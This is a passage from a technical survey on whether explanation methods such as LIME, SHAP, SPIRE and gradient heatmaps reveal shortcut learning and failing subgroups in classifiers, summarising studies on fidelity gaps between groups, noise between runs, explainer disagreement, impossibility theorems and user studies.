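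SPIRE can search for shortcuts as well as check suspected ones. Plumb and colleagues tested about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 in which removing one object changed the prediction for the other at least 40% of the time. In some pairs, one object made the model less likely to detect the other, as a cat did with a tie. Correlations in the data would not have reliably identified these pairs. The model relied on people to detect toothbrushes, for example, although people were no more common in photographs with toothbrushes than in the rest. In a separate experiment, they trained models on 13 pairs of objects with correlations of varying strength. For five of the pairs, the models showed little or no sign of relying on the second object even when the correlation was nearly perfect.

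SPIRE repairs a model by retraining it on edited photographs in which the suspected object no longer helps to predict the label. For the 29 pairs in COCO, this reduced the accuracy gap between photographs with and without the suspected object by about 14% when the target was present and by 28% when it was absent. Average precision rose from 46.2% to 47.3% on balanced data, where the two objects were independent, and fell from 64.1% to 63.7% on the original data. SPIRE also found that a model that distinguished runways from streets relied on aeroplanes. After retraining, this model improved much more, from 48.9% to 83.2% on balanced data.

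SPIRE's main drawback is that its standard version needs the outline of every object, so it can only find shortcuts that someone has already labelled. For a set of skin photographs without outlines, the researchers already knew that the model used brightly coloured stickers to tell benign growths from malignant ones, and they located the stickers by clustering patches of similar pixels. The dataset had too few malignant growths with stickers for a reliable error rate, so they had to measure accuracy partly on edited images.

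## When the surrogate misdescribes the model

An analyst can't use an explanation to find the right subgroup if it misdescribes the model there. LIME's surrogate only approximates the model, and the approximation may be good for one group of people and bad for another. Its weights also vary from run to run, depend partly on inputs that could never occur, and often conflict with the attributions from other methods.

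### Unequal fidelity

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how well LIME and SHAP imitate a model for people of different sexes or races. For each test case, they checked whether the surrogate's output was on the same side of 0.5 as the model's. A group's fidelity F is the share of its cases where the two agreed. They used two measures to compare groups:

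gap from average = F(all cases) − F(worst group)

gap between groups = average of |F(a) − F(b)| over all pairs of groups

They trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each of four datasets. The table gives LIME's gaps in percentage points, averaged over five repetitions.

| Dataset and prediction | Groups | Gap from average, logistic regression | Gap from average, neural network | Gap between groups, neural network |
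| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult: income above $50,000 | 2 (sex) | 0.8 | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| LSAC: law student passes the bar exam | 5 (race) | 2.0 | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| MIMIC: patient dies in intensive care | 2 (sex) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism: defendant reoffends | 2 (race) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The gaps were smaller for logistic regression, probably because a linear surrogate suits it better. The 21.4 figure is less certain than it looks, because the test set had only about 2,000 students in five groups and picking the worst of the five makes the gap larger by chance.

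The worst-explained group can be the majority. With two groups, a group's gap from the average equals the gap between the groups multiplied by the other group's share of the data. On Adult, the worse-explained group's gap from the average (6.9) is about a third of the gap between the groups (20.6), so that group made up about two-thirds of the cases and must have been the men. For global surrogates, the majority had the lowest fidelity in seven of 16 comparisons.

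SHAP had no gap when it used every feature. Its attributions add up to the model's output for the case, so its surrogate always agrees with the model on that case. This doesn't show that SHAP describes the model's behaviour around the case any better. SHAP did have gaps once the researchers limited the number of features, and LIME's gaps also tended to grow. People usually read short explanations, so the gaps in ordinary use may be larger than the figures in the table.

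A LIME surrogate's agreement with the model at a single point can also be misleading. When Balagopalan and colleagues spread the perturbed samples very widely, fidelity rose to nearly 100% because the distant samples had almost no weight and the surrogate only had to fit the original case. Such a fit reveals very little about which features matter.

The same paper proves how these errors affect a comparison between two groups. If B is the model's average output in a group and E is the surrogate's, then

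E₁ − E₀ = (B₁ − B₀) + (e₁ − e₀)

where e is the surrogate's average error in each group. Suppose the model's average output is 0.30 in one group and 0.20 in the other. If the surrogate is 0.05 too low on average in the first group and correct on average in the second, the difference between the groups will look half as large as it is. Errors in opposite directions cancel, however. On Adult, the neural network's average errors differed by only 0.8 points between men and women, despite the gap of 20.6 points in agreement. A group average can therefore be roughly right even when many of the individual explanations are not.

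To narrow LIME's gaps between groups, the researchers used Just Train Twice, which fits the surrogate once, gives more weight to the perturbed samples it got wrong, and fits it again. This helped for neural networks on three of the four datasets, but gaps of one to two points remained. Balancing the groups in the data used to fit a global decision tree mostly didn't help. Training a fairer neural network cut the tree's gap between groups on LSAC from 7.4 points to 0.8, but that network predicted "pass" for more than 99% of students, which made it easy for the tree to imitate.

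Their most useful recommendation is to measure fidelity separately for each group. This needs no true labels.

### Small subgroups

An average can hide low fidelity in a small subgroup, just as it can hide a high error rate there. If the surrogates agree with the model in 50% of cases in a subgroup that makes up 5% of the data, and in 97.4% of cases elsewhere, the average agreement is still 95%.

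LIME also draws few samples from small subgroups. Suppose a table has ten columns, and a subgroup is defined by a particular quartile on each of two features. With the library's default settings, only one in 16 perturbed samples meets both conditions, and these samples carry about 7% of the total weight. With three conditions, the figures are one in 64 and about 2%. LIME therefore fits the surrogate mostly to the model's behaviour outside the subgroup, even when explaining a case inside it. A linear surrogate also can't represent a rule that applies only when several conditions hold together, as the "A and B" example showed.

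Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that rare groups may be harder to approximate, but they didn't test combinations such as race and sex because the samples would have been too small. We therefore can't tell from their results how low fidelity falls in a subgroup such as "age over 70 and low blood pressure". An analyst could check by fitting a surrogate to one member of the subgroup and comparing its outputs with the model's for the other members. If the outputs differ widely, the explanation doesn't apply to the subgroup as a whole.

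### Noise between runs

LIME draws its perturbed samples at random, so explaining the same case twice gives slightly different weights. Parv Patel measured how much this matters in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, the comparison of original and binned features mentioned earlier. He trained a random forest on Adult and, leaving the model unchanged, replaced each person's age with the midpoint of a range, using three, five or ten ranges. He compared the attributions for age before and after. With three ranges of equal width, for example, everyone under about 41 was assigned an age of 29.2.

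To judge the size of these changes, Patel ran each method repeatedly on the original data with different random seeds. The typical change in the age attribution between two such runs is the noise floor. The table shows the typical change caused by binning, divided by this noise floor.

| Ranges for age | KernelSHAP | LIME |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 |
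| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3, equal numbers of people | 17.0 | 1.2 |
| 5, equal numbers of people | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| 10, equal numbers of people | 2.4 | 0.1 |

KernelSHAP's change was above its noise floor in all six conditions, but LIME's was in only two. A change below the floor means that someone who ran LIME once on each version of the data couldn't distinguish the effect of binning from noise. Binning could still have had an effect, because Patel used the same random samples before and after binning, but different ones to calculate the floor.

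LIME's attributions also varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between repeats as KernelSHAP's, after adjusting for their different scales. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because KernelSHAP used about 60,000 runs of the forest per explanation and LIME used 5,000. The ranking of features was much steadier than the size of the attributions. For both methods, the three most important features were typically the same before and after binning. An analyst can therefore rely more on a shortlist of features than on a comparison of how much age matters in two groups.

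Before reading anything into such a comparison, the analyst can apply the same test to the groups:

1. Explain the cases in both groups several times, with new random seeds each time.
2. Calculate the difference between the groups' average attributions in each run.
3. Check whether this difference is large compared with its variation between runs.

Averaging explanations removes much of the noise if they use independent random samples. If the noise in one explanation has a standard deviation of 0.05, averaging 50 explanations reduces it to 0.007, but averaging five reduces it only to 0.022. The test therefore matters most when the subgroup is small or the analyst has explained only a few of its members. Reusing one seed for every case can prevent averaging from removing the noise, because similar cases will then have similar errors.

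Checking LIME's stability may not take many extra runs. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) reports that its stability estimates for LIME depended little on the number of runs, although with only five runs it overestimated the differences between features on one dataset.

The noise also depends on the model. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) reports LIME stability scores for four types of model on three datasets. Random forests had the highest score on all three, between 0.75 and 0.83. LightGBM, the type of model in the sepsis study, had the lowest score on two, falling to 0.52 on data about employees leaving their jobs. In *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026), LIME's stability on a dataset with one type of classifier had a correlation of only about 0.43 with its stability with another, compared with 0.88 for the method the paper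 proposes. An analyst comparing two models therefore needs a separate noise floor for each.

Passing this test rules out only one kind of error. A surrogate that makes the same mistake in every run will pass easily.

### Unrealistic samples

LIME's perturbed samples can be unrealistic, as in the earlier example of height and weight. Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, tested how far these samples are from real data. For each of 717 newsgroup posts, they compared LIME's samples with the n most similar training posts. They used a statistical test to check for differences in the inputs (data shift) and in the classifier's outputs (label shift).

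| n | Posts with data shift | Posts with label shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 58% | 33% |
| 20 | 100% | 72% |
| 100 | 100% | 99.9% |

Some of this shift is intentional, since a post with half its words missing isn't supposed to look like a real one. The test also detects smaller differences as n grows. In addition, 100 posts are nearly a tenth of the training set, so many of them may not be very similar to the post in question. The label shift is the greater concern, because the surrogate is fitted to outputs unlike those the classifier gives to real posts. Rahnama and Boström also found low fidelity, which in some cases fell as the shift increased. They suggest sampling real training cases near the input instead, as LACE does.

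Their study covers text and images, but the consequences for subgroups are easier to see in a table. Suppose a hospital records kidney failure in one column and dialysis in another, and the two columns match for every patient. One model predicts high risk from kidney failure, a second from dialysis, and a third only when both are present. The three models make the same prediction for each real patient, so their error rates are identical in every subgroup. But their LIME explanations differ, because LIME also runs the models on artificial patients who have one condition without the other. This difference is harmless while the columns match exactly, because "patients with kidney failure" and "patients on dialysis" are the same people. If the columns differ for 2% of patients, these become different subgroups, and the analyst needs labelled cases from that 2% to find out which description fits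 the errors.

When features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that a ranking of the features then can't be faithful to each model, stay the same across the models, and order every pair of features all at once. The proof doesn't depend on the type of model, and the paper's accompanying code verifies it in the proof checker Lean. One workaround is to average attributions over many trained models, which makes them less faithful to each one. This is better suited to studying the data than to finding where a particular model fails.

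A developer can also make a biased model's explanations look harmless, so an outside auditor shouldn't treat a reassuring explanation as evidence that the model is sound.

### Explainers that disagree

Many analysts run several explanation methods and look for agreement. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Twenty-two said they almost always compared methods this way, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. Nearly all thought the raw values from different methods could not be compared.

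The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. Suppose LIME ranks a defendant's features as age (+), prior offences (+) and sex (−), while SHAP ranks them as age (+), sex (+) and prior offences (+).

| Measure | What it compares | Score in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature agreement | Share of the top features that both methods include | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that also have the same rank | 0.33 |
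| Sign agreement | Share that both include with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same rank and sign | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | Overall similarity of the two orders | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of features in the same order | 0.67 |

Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods, which measure how a model's output responds to tiny changes in the input. They used enough samples that random noise can't explain much of the disagreement. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple cases. Feature agreement was higher, but any two lists of five features out of seven must share at least three. On news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. Disagreement tended to be greater with more features,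 and similar or greater with a more complex model.

LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90. This isn't strong evidence that both were right, because the two methods work similarly and may make the same mistakes.

In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations of COMPAS predictions. In 68% of their answers, they judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. In 86% of their answers about how they would resolve disagreements, they either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or said they had no solution.

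*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explainers agree more. This changes the model, so it can't help someone investigate one already in use. Two methods can also agree on a wrong answer. If LIME suggests "over 70" and SHAP suggests "low blood pressure", an analyst looking for a failing subgroup would do better to count the errors in both groups and in their overlap.

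### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Error counts can't settle a disagreement about why a model fails. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some attribution methods can't reliably answer a simpler question, which is how the model's output would change if one feature changed slightly. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties:

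- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over a set of baseline cases.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, one of the gradient methods in the study by Krishna and colleagues. LIME isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

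In a model with one feature, the feature's SHAP value is the output for the case minus the average output. If both are 0.5, the value is zero, whether the output is flat around the case or is rising steeply and happens to equal the average there. You can't tell which from the value, because it depends on what the model does far from the case.

The theorem makes two assumptions. The feature must be continuous, with some baseline values outside the range of changes under consideration. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to include functions made of straight-line pieces, as it is for most neural networks. Under these conditions, any test that uses only the attributions satisfies

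specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where both are worst-case values over all the models in question. If a test always has at least an 80% chance of detecting that a model responds to a feature, there must be models that ignore the feature for which it gives a false alarm at least 80% of the time. Random guessing does equally well.

Real models might be easier to explain than the worst case, so the researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether explanations could identify if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. But this version of LIME added a little random noise to each input instead of using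 the library's quartiles, so the result may not apply to the default explanations, which are much less local.

Bilodeau and colleagues also show what remains possible. The methods they study recover a linear model exactly, and a gradient correctly describes the effect of a small enough change. For larger changes, an analyst can alter the feature many times and run the model on each version. If L limits how fast the output can change, δ is the largest change to the feature and ε is the smallest effect of interest, then n runs detect a real effect with probability

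1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

and never give a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs are enough for a 92% chance. Testing ten features jointly takes about 20,000 runs, because the number grows exponentially with the number of features.

An analyst could check whether a model relies on heart rate in a suspected subgroup by changing the members' heart rates and counting how many predictions change. SPIRE does something similar when it covers people in photographs of tennis rackets. The altered cases can still be unrealistic, but the analyst chooses and can inspect them.

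### More stable versions of LIME

*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) reviews many attempts to improve LIME and warns that its weaknesses are connected, so fixing one can make another worse. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) lists the limits of several versions of LIME.

| Version | Change to LIME | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
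| DLIME | Replaces random samples with a cluster of similar data | May miss subtle patterns in the model |
| GLIME | Uses unbiased sampling | The surrogate may still be too simple |
| BayLIME | Adds prior knowledge about the weights | A wrong prior introduces bias |
| OptiLIME | Searches for a kernel width that balances fidelity and stability | Takes a lot of computation |

The simplest improvement is to draw more samples. In *ExpProof* (2025), fidelity rose on every dataset when the number of samples increased from 300 to 5,000. But the earlier analysis by Garreau and von Luxburg showed that more samples only bring the weights closer to fixed values, which may still describe the model badly.

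Stability alone is easy to achieve, since fixing the random seed makes LIME return the same explanation every time. DLIME is repeatable for a better reason, which is that it fits the surrogate to a cluster of training data instead of random perturbations, but it handles small subgroups poorly. If a subgroup has 20 members in a cluster of 500, the surrogate will mostly describe the other 480.

More realistic samples don't guarantee stability either. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) explains a classifier's predictions on 100 photographs ten times each, with ordinary LIME and with two versions that fill the hidden patches with plausible image content. Agreement between runs, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.89 for ordinary LIME and 0.85 and 0.72 for the other two. The realistic versions may still describe the model better, but this test doesn't measure that.

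Other researchers have replaced the linear surrogate. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) reports that HF-LIME, its non-linear version of LIME, had significantly lower error than ordinary LIME on every dataset and classifier tested. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos fit a decision tree to the perturbed samples, convert it into a small neural network with gradual instead of abrupt splits, and train it further. They report that this gives consistently higher fidelity than the usual surrogates.

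A tree is promising for finding subgroups because it can directly represent a rule such as "over 70 and low blood pressure". The analyst has to read the tree's rules to benefit, because reducing them to one weight per feature loses the combination of conditions. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also average fidelity over the whole dataset, so an analyst who uses their method still has to measure fidelity inside the subgroup.

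## Whether people find failures they were not told about

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if the reader draws the right conclusion from it. The students in the husky experiment saw images chosen to expose a conspicuous shortcut, but an analyst auditing a real model doesn't know whether there is a shortcut, what it is, or which cases would show it.

### A hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background

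In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted shortcuts in image classifiers and tested whether explanations revealed them. The classifiers estimated a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, graded arthritis from a knee X-ray, or identified dog breeds. The researchers marked the training images of one class with a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. For example, they put the tag "MGH" on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

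To check that a model had learned the shortcut, they calculated a spurious score:

score = P( the model predicts class j after the mark is added | it predicted another class before )

Here j is the class that had the mark in training. They treated a model as relying on the shortcut if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three marks.

They then explained both kinds of model with four gradient-based methods and compared the heatmaps using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity. Identical images score 1 and random ones score close to 0. They regard 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for hand X-rays. The ranges cover plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of noisy copies of an image) and Integrated Gradients. The figures in brackets are for Guided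 Backpropagation, which passes only positive signals backwards through the network.

| Measure | Heatmaps compared | Tag | Blur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known signal | The shortcut model's for a marked image, and an ideal one that highlights only the mark | 0.65–0.67 (0.81) | 0.19–0.21 (0.13) |
| Cause for concern | The shortcut model's and the sound model's for an unmarked image | 0.35–0.39 (0.75) | 0.24–0.29 (0.64) |
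| False alarm | The shortcut model's and the sound model's for a marked image | 0.51–0.55 (0.68) | 0.47–0.49 (0.51) |

A high score is good for the known-signal measure and bad for the other two. The heatmaps showed the tag fairly well but not the blur. Across the three tasks, known-signal scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag and from 0.13 to 0.35 for the blur.

The false alarms are a serious problem because the heatmaps often highlighted the tag even when the model ignored it. For dogs, the sound model's plain gradient heatmaps were slightly more similar to the ideal "tag only" heatmap (0.76) than the shortcut model's were (0.71), so an analyst would have had as much reason to blame the tag in the sound model as in the shortcut model.

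The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that the heatmaps don't reveal an unknown shortcut. But on their scale, scores of 0.35 to 0.39 mean that the two models' heatmaps were only weakly similar, so the shortcut may have changed them noticeably. To tell whether it did, readers would need to know how similar the heatmaps of two sound models are, which the paper doesn't report. An analyst usually has only one model and no sound version to compare it with, so it is more useful to ask what people conclude from the explanations they see.

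### What 200 people concluded

The same paper asked 200 people to assess classifiers of dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and gave the other group no warning. Participants saw the model's predictions, either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation:

- SmoothGrad heatmaps
- concept activation scores, which measure how strongly a class depends on a concept, such as floppy ears, that someone has defined with example images
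- a ranking of the training images that most influenced a prediction.

They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

| Evidence | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
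| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-image ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No group clearly rejected the model that relied on a shortcut unless they had been warned. Among those who were warned, only the people who saw concept scores clearly rejected it, and their scores included one for the shortcut itself. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when the shortcut is unknown.

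People who saw explanations without a warning gave the shortcut model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from those who saw only predictions. The difference in mean ratings was significant for all three methods: SmoothGrad, concept activation and training-image ranking. SmoothGrad and concept activation therefore seem to have raised some doubt about the model. The training-image ranking probably didn't help, since people who saw it gave the sound model a 3 as well. A rating of 3 also doesn't show whether anyone identified the shortcut, which an analyst would have to do before looking for the subgroup where the model fails.

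### Why explaining the errors may not help

A heatmap can highlight only what is in the image. If a model uses a hospital tag to recognise children before puberty, its explanation of an X-ray without a tag will highlight bones or background, and nothing will look wrong. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise analysts to use images that contain the suspected shortcut, and to explain the output for the class that the shortcut accompanies. Analysts need luck or a prior suspicion to choose the right image. Choosing the class is easier, because a model with a spurious score above 0.85 nearly always predicts that class when the tag is present.

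The chance of seeing a tagged image depends on how common the tag is. If a fifth of the images have the tag, as with the copyright tag on the horse photographs, 20 randomly chosen explanations will almost certainly include at least one tagged image. If only 1% have it, the chance is 18%.

Explaining only the errors can make a model's reliance on a feature harder to find. A model that relies on the tag will tend to miss children whose X-rays don't have one, so explanations of these errors can't highlight it. Similarly, the pneumothorax model described at the start did worst on patients without a chest drain, but the drain would appear in explanations of patients it diagnosed correctly. An analyst who follows the common advice to explain the mistakes could read every one of these missed cases without learning that the model relies on drains.

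The other two kinds of explanation have the same limitation, because someone has to think of the tag as a concept before testing it, or choose a tagged image before ranking the training images. Adebayo and colleagues also tried ACE, which finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tested, and it didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

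### How far the result applies to LIME

The 2022 study didn't test LIME, but users of LIME would also have to choose the right image. LIME hides patches of an image and never adds new ones, so no perturbed copy of an untagged X-ray will contain a tag. With text, LIME likewise deletes words and never adds them.

With tabular data, by contrast, LIME also tries values that the original case doesn't have. Suppose a model relies on a column that records whether a portable scanner took the X-ray. LIME will run the model on copies of a patient's record with both values and can give the column a large weight, even if that patient's X-ray came from a fixed scanner. The analyst doesn't need to find a patient with a portable X-ray first, but still has to realise that the scanner is a shortcut and not a sign of how ill the patient is.

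Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) did include LIME among the 15 methods they tested in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs using pictures that showed every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network classified the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the shortcut. LIME's explanations had a similarity of 0.59 to an ideal map that highlighted only the background, close to the 0.62 for plain gradients. LIME can show a large, visible shortcut about as well as the gradient methods when the explained image contains it. Neither study tested whether people could find an unknown shortcut with LIME.

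The 2020 study also tested whether explanations reveal wrong labels in the training data, another possible cause of a failing subgroup. The researchers reversed 10% of the labels, then compared explanations of the same image from a model trained with the right label and a model trained with the wrong one. Similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across all methods, including LIME, so an analyst would probably not notice the difference.

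In another study, 54 people, most with some experience of machine learning, rated dog-breed classifiers using gradient-based heatmaps. Participants rejected the classifiers with obvious faults, such as random training labels, because the predicted breeds were wrong, and they rarely cited the heatmaps. Another classifier relied on the background, which was a different scene for each breed, and participants saw it applied to images with those backgrounds. Its median rating was 2 with two of the heatmap methods and 3 with the third. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps highlighted an unexpected part of the image, but some still recommended the model. These ratings are somewhat better than those from the 2022 study, perhaps because the background fills much of the picture and all the images shown contained the shortcut.

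### Practitioners looking for bugs

Professionals with better tools might do more than rate a model. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (2022), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues gave 18 machine-learning practitioners an hour each to investigate a classifier of ten bird species. They knew the model might need improvement but not what was wrong with it.

The researchers had planted several faults by choosing the training images. For example, every training photograph of a gila woodpecker included a cactus, and the model learned to use the cactus to identify the bird. The pine grosbeaks in the training set were mostly red males, so the model often misclassified the yellow females as goldfinches. Some of these faults caused errors in the test data, while others led to correct predictions based on the wrong features.

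The participants used an interactive tool that showed a table of errors, SmoothGrad heatmaps, information about each species, and lists of the features the model used most. To make the lists, crowd workers named what the heatmaps highlighted, and software counted how often each feature occurred with each prediction.

Two-thirds of the participants identified bugs. The average was 3.5 bugs with suitable corrections, and the most successful participants found seven. These results are much more encouraging than those of Adebayo and colleagues, but the counts reflect some help from the researchers, who discussed four specific failures with the participants after they had explored the tool freely. The study also had no comparison group without explanations, and the table of errors alone would have exposed some of the faults.

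The participants started with the errors and didn't consider faults behind correct predictions unless the researchers prompted them, though some found such faults by accident when they saw strange heatmaps for correctly classified birds nearby. Five people used the dataset-wide lists to judge the model's features and quickly noticed suspicious ones such as "cactus" and "water". This is good evidence for combining explanations before showing them to people, because a list can include features from images that nobody would have thought to open.

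Participants in the study also made errors of interpretation. One saw signs of a colour bias in a few images, looked for more examples that fitted, and stopped investigating other faults. Several assumed that any feature the model used in its correct predictions must be relevant, so they blamed the features in the misclassified images. Only two people asked how the software computed the heatmaps, and no one considered that the highlighted pixels might be partly noise.

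### When explanations help people predict a model

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran the largest of these studies, with 1,150 people recruited online. They argue that someone who understands a model should be able to predict its output for a new image. Each participant studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images, and did this three times. Some saw heatmaps during the study phase, but nobody saw them during the test. The researchers measured a method's usefulness as

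utility = accuracy of people who saw explanations / accuracy of people who did not

and averaged this ratio over the three sessions. They tested six methods on three pairs of classes.

| Images | What the model had to distinguish | Final accuracy without explanations | Highest utility | Methods significantly better than none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dogs and wolves | Huskies and wolves, using a biased model | 62.9% | 1.34 | 3 of 6 |
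| Leaves | Two plant families that look alike to non-experts | 78.6% | 1.13 | 3 of 6 |
| Foxes | Kit foxes and red foxes, which the model often confused | 58.8% | 1.00 | None |

The husky result is the best evidence that explanations can reveal a shortcut to people who haven't been told about it. In the last session, participants who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps correctly predicted the biased model's output 84.1% of the time. Unlike the original husky experiment, this one had a comparison group, as well as a control group that saw heatmaps unrelated to the model. The unrelated heatmaps had a utility of 0.95, so the benefit didn't come from having something extra to look at.

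The fox task is closer to an investigation of errors, since the model had misclassified half of the images. None of the methods helped. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which regions the model uses but not which features of those regions matter. If the model uses the ears to distinguish two kinds of fox, highlighting the ears doesn't show whether their shape, size or colour matters. Methods were also less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, which supports this explanation. But that pattern comes from only three pairs of classes, so other differences between the tasks could also explain it.

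LIME wasn't among the six methods, but one of them, Occlusion, also covers parts of an image and records how the output changes. Its utility was 1.22 for huskies and wolves and 0.92 for foxes. LIME would probably show the same difference on images. On tabular data, LIME gives the feature and its range, which is some of the information that a heatmap lacks.

More faithful explanations weren't more useful to people. In the two tasks where explanations helped, some of the methods with the best faithfulness scores were among the least useful. So the more accurate surrogates described in the previous section may not make analysts any better at finding failures.

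### Quick readers, trusting readers and machine readers

Recent studies suggest that people often don't read explanations closely. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), many participants missed an attention test placed inside the explanation, although the test was too well hidden, according to the paper. Those who looked at the explanation for less than two seconds made the right final decision 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those who looked for more than 20 seconds, but people may have spent longer on harder cases. A glance may be enough to decide a single case, but it is a poor way to notice a small tag that recurs across hundreds of images.

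A convincing explanation can also discourage people from looking for errors. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) studied language models, which explain their answers in words. People who found an explanation helpful were more likely to believe a wrong answer. The explanations they rated most helpful had been produced independently of the model's reasoning. Most of the answers in the study were wrong, so distrust was correct more often than it usually would be. Written arguments may also persuade people in ways that a list of LIME weights doesn't.

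Software may be able to do some of the work of reading explanations. The pipeline in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* uses an audio-language model to describe sounds that recur in the explanations. The researchers planted five misleading sounds in the training data, and classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. The pipeline clearly identified three, described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound, and raised no false alarms. Four shortcuts are too few to estimate a success rate, but software can read every explanation, so people don't have to guess which ones to open.

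### Reading groups of errors

Methods that search directly for high error rates sometimes still need a person to interpret the results. DivExplorer describes the subgroups it finds, which probably helped the students in its user study. But methods that search images without recorded properties often return a set of pictures, and someone has to work out what they have in common.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how well people find failures they were not told about. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and used two similar slice discovery methods, Domino and PlaneSpot, to find groups of images with many errors. For comparison, they also made groups of randomly chosen misclassified images.

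Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups. For each group, they saw up to 20 images and described the kind of image they thought the model did badly on, such as "broccoli on pizza". The researchers collected images that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was more than 20 percentage points below the average for that object. Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching images to check.

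| Source of the images | Correct descriptions | Average number of images matching the description, out of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino did significantly better than random errors. This is encouraging, but more than a quarter of the descriptions were still wrong, even though every group came from a search that used the true labels.

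A description that fitted most of the images was no more likely to be correct. Among the slice discovery groups, 60% of the descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images were correct, compared with 61% overall. This is probably, again, because people could not see how many similar images the model got right. If a model misses 30 of 300 giraffes standing behind trees, a method that looks for errors can show 20 of the misses together. "Giraffes behind trees" would fit all 20 images, although the model detects 90% of the giraffes behind trees.

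People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups found by Domino and PlaneSpot. They gave three different descriptions for 30% of the groups. An analyst working alone could easily settle on a description that another analyst would not have considered, so Johnson and colleagues recommend tools that let people check their hypotheses immediately and show them counterexamples.

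*UNMASK* (2026) includes a check of this kind for text classifiers. It takes a suspected cue and the label that usually accompanies it, then finds training texts that contain the cue but have a different true label. If the model predicts the usual label for these texts significantly more often than for texts without the cue, the cue is tested further with altered texts. The first test uses real texts and doesn't depend on how anyone interprets an explanation.

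But the test needs counterexamples, and data with a strong shortcut contain few. In the newsgroup data used to test LIME, only about two in 1,000 training posts contained the word "Posting" without belonging to the atheism class. The analyst would have to find or create more, as Adebayo and colleagues did by adding tags to X-rays.
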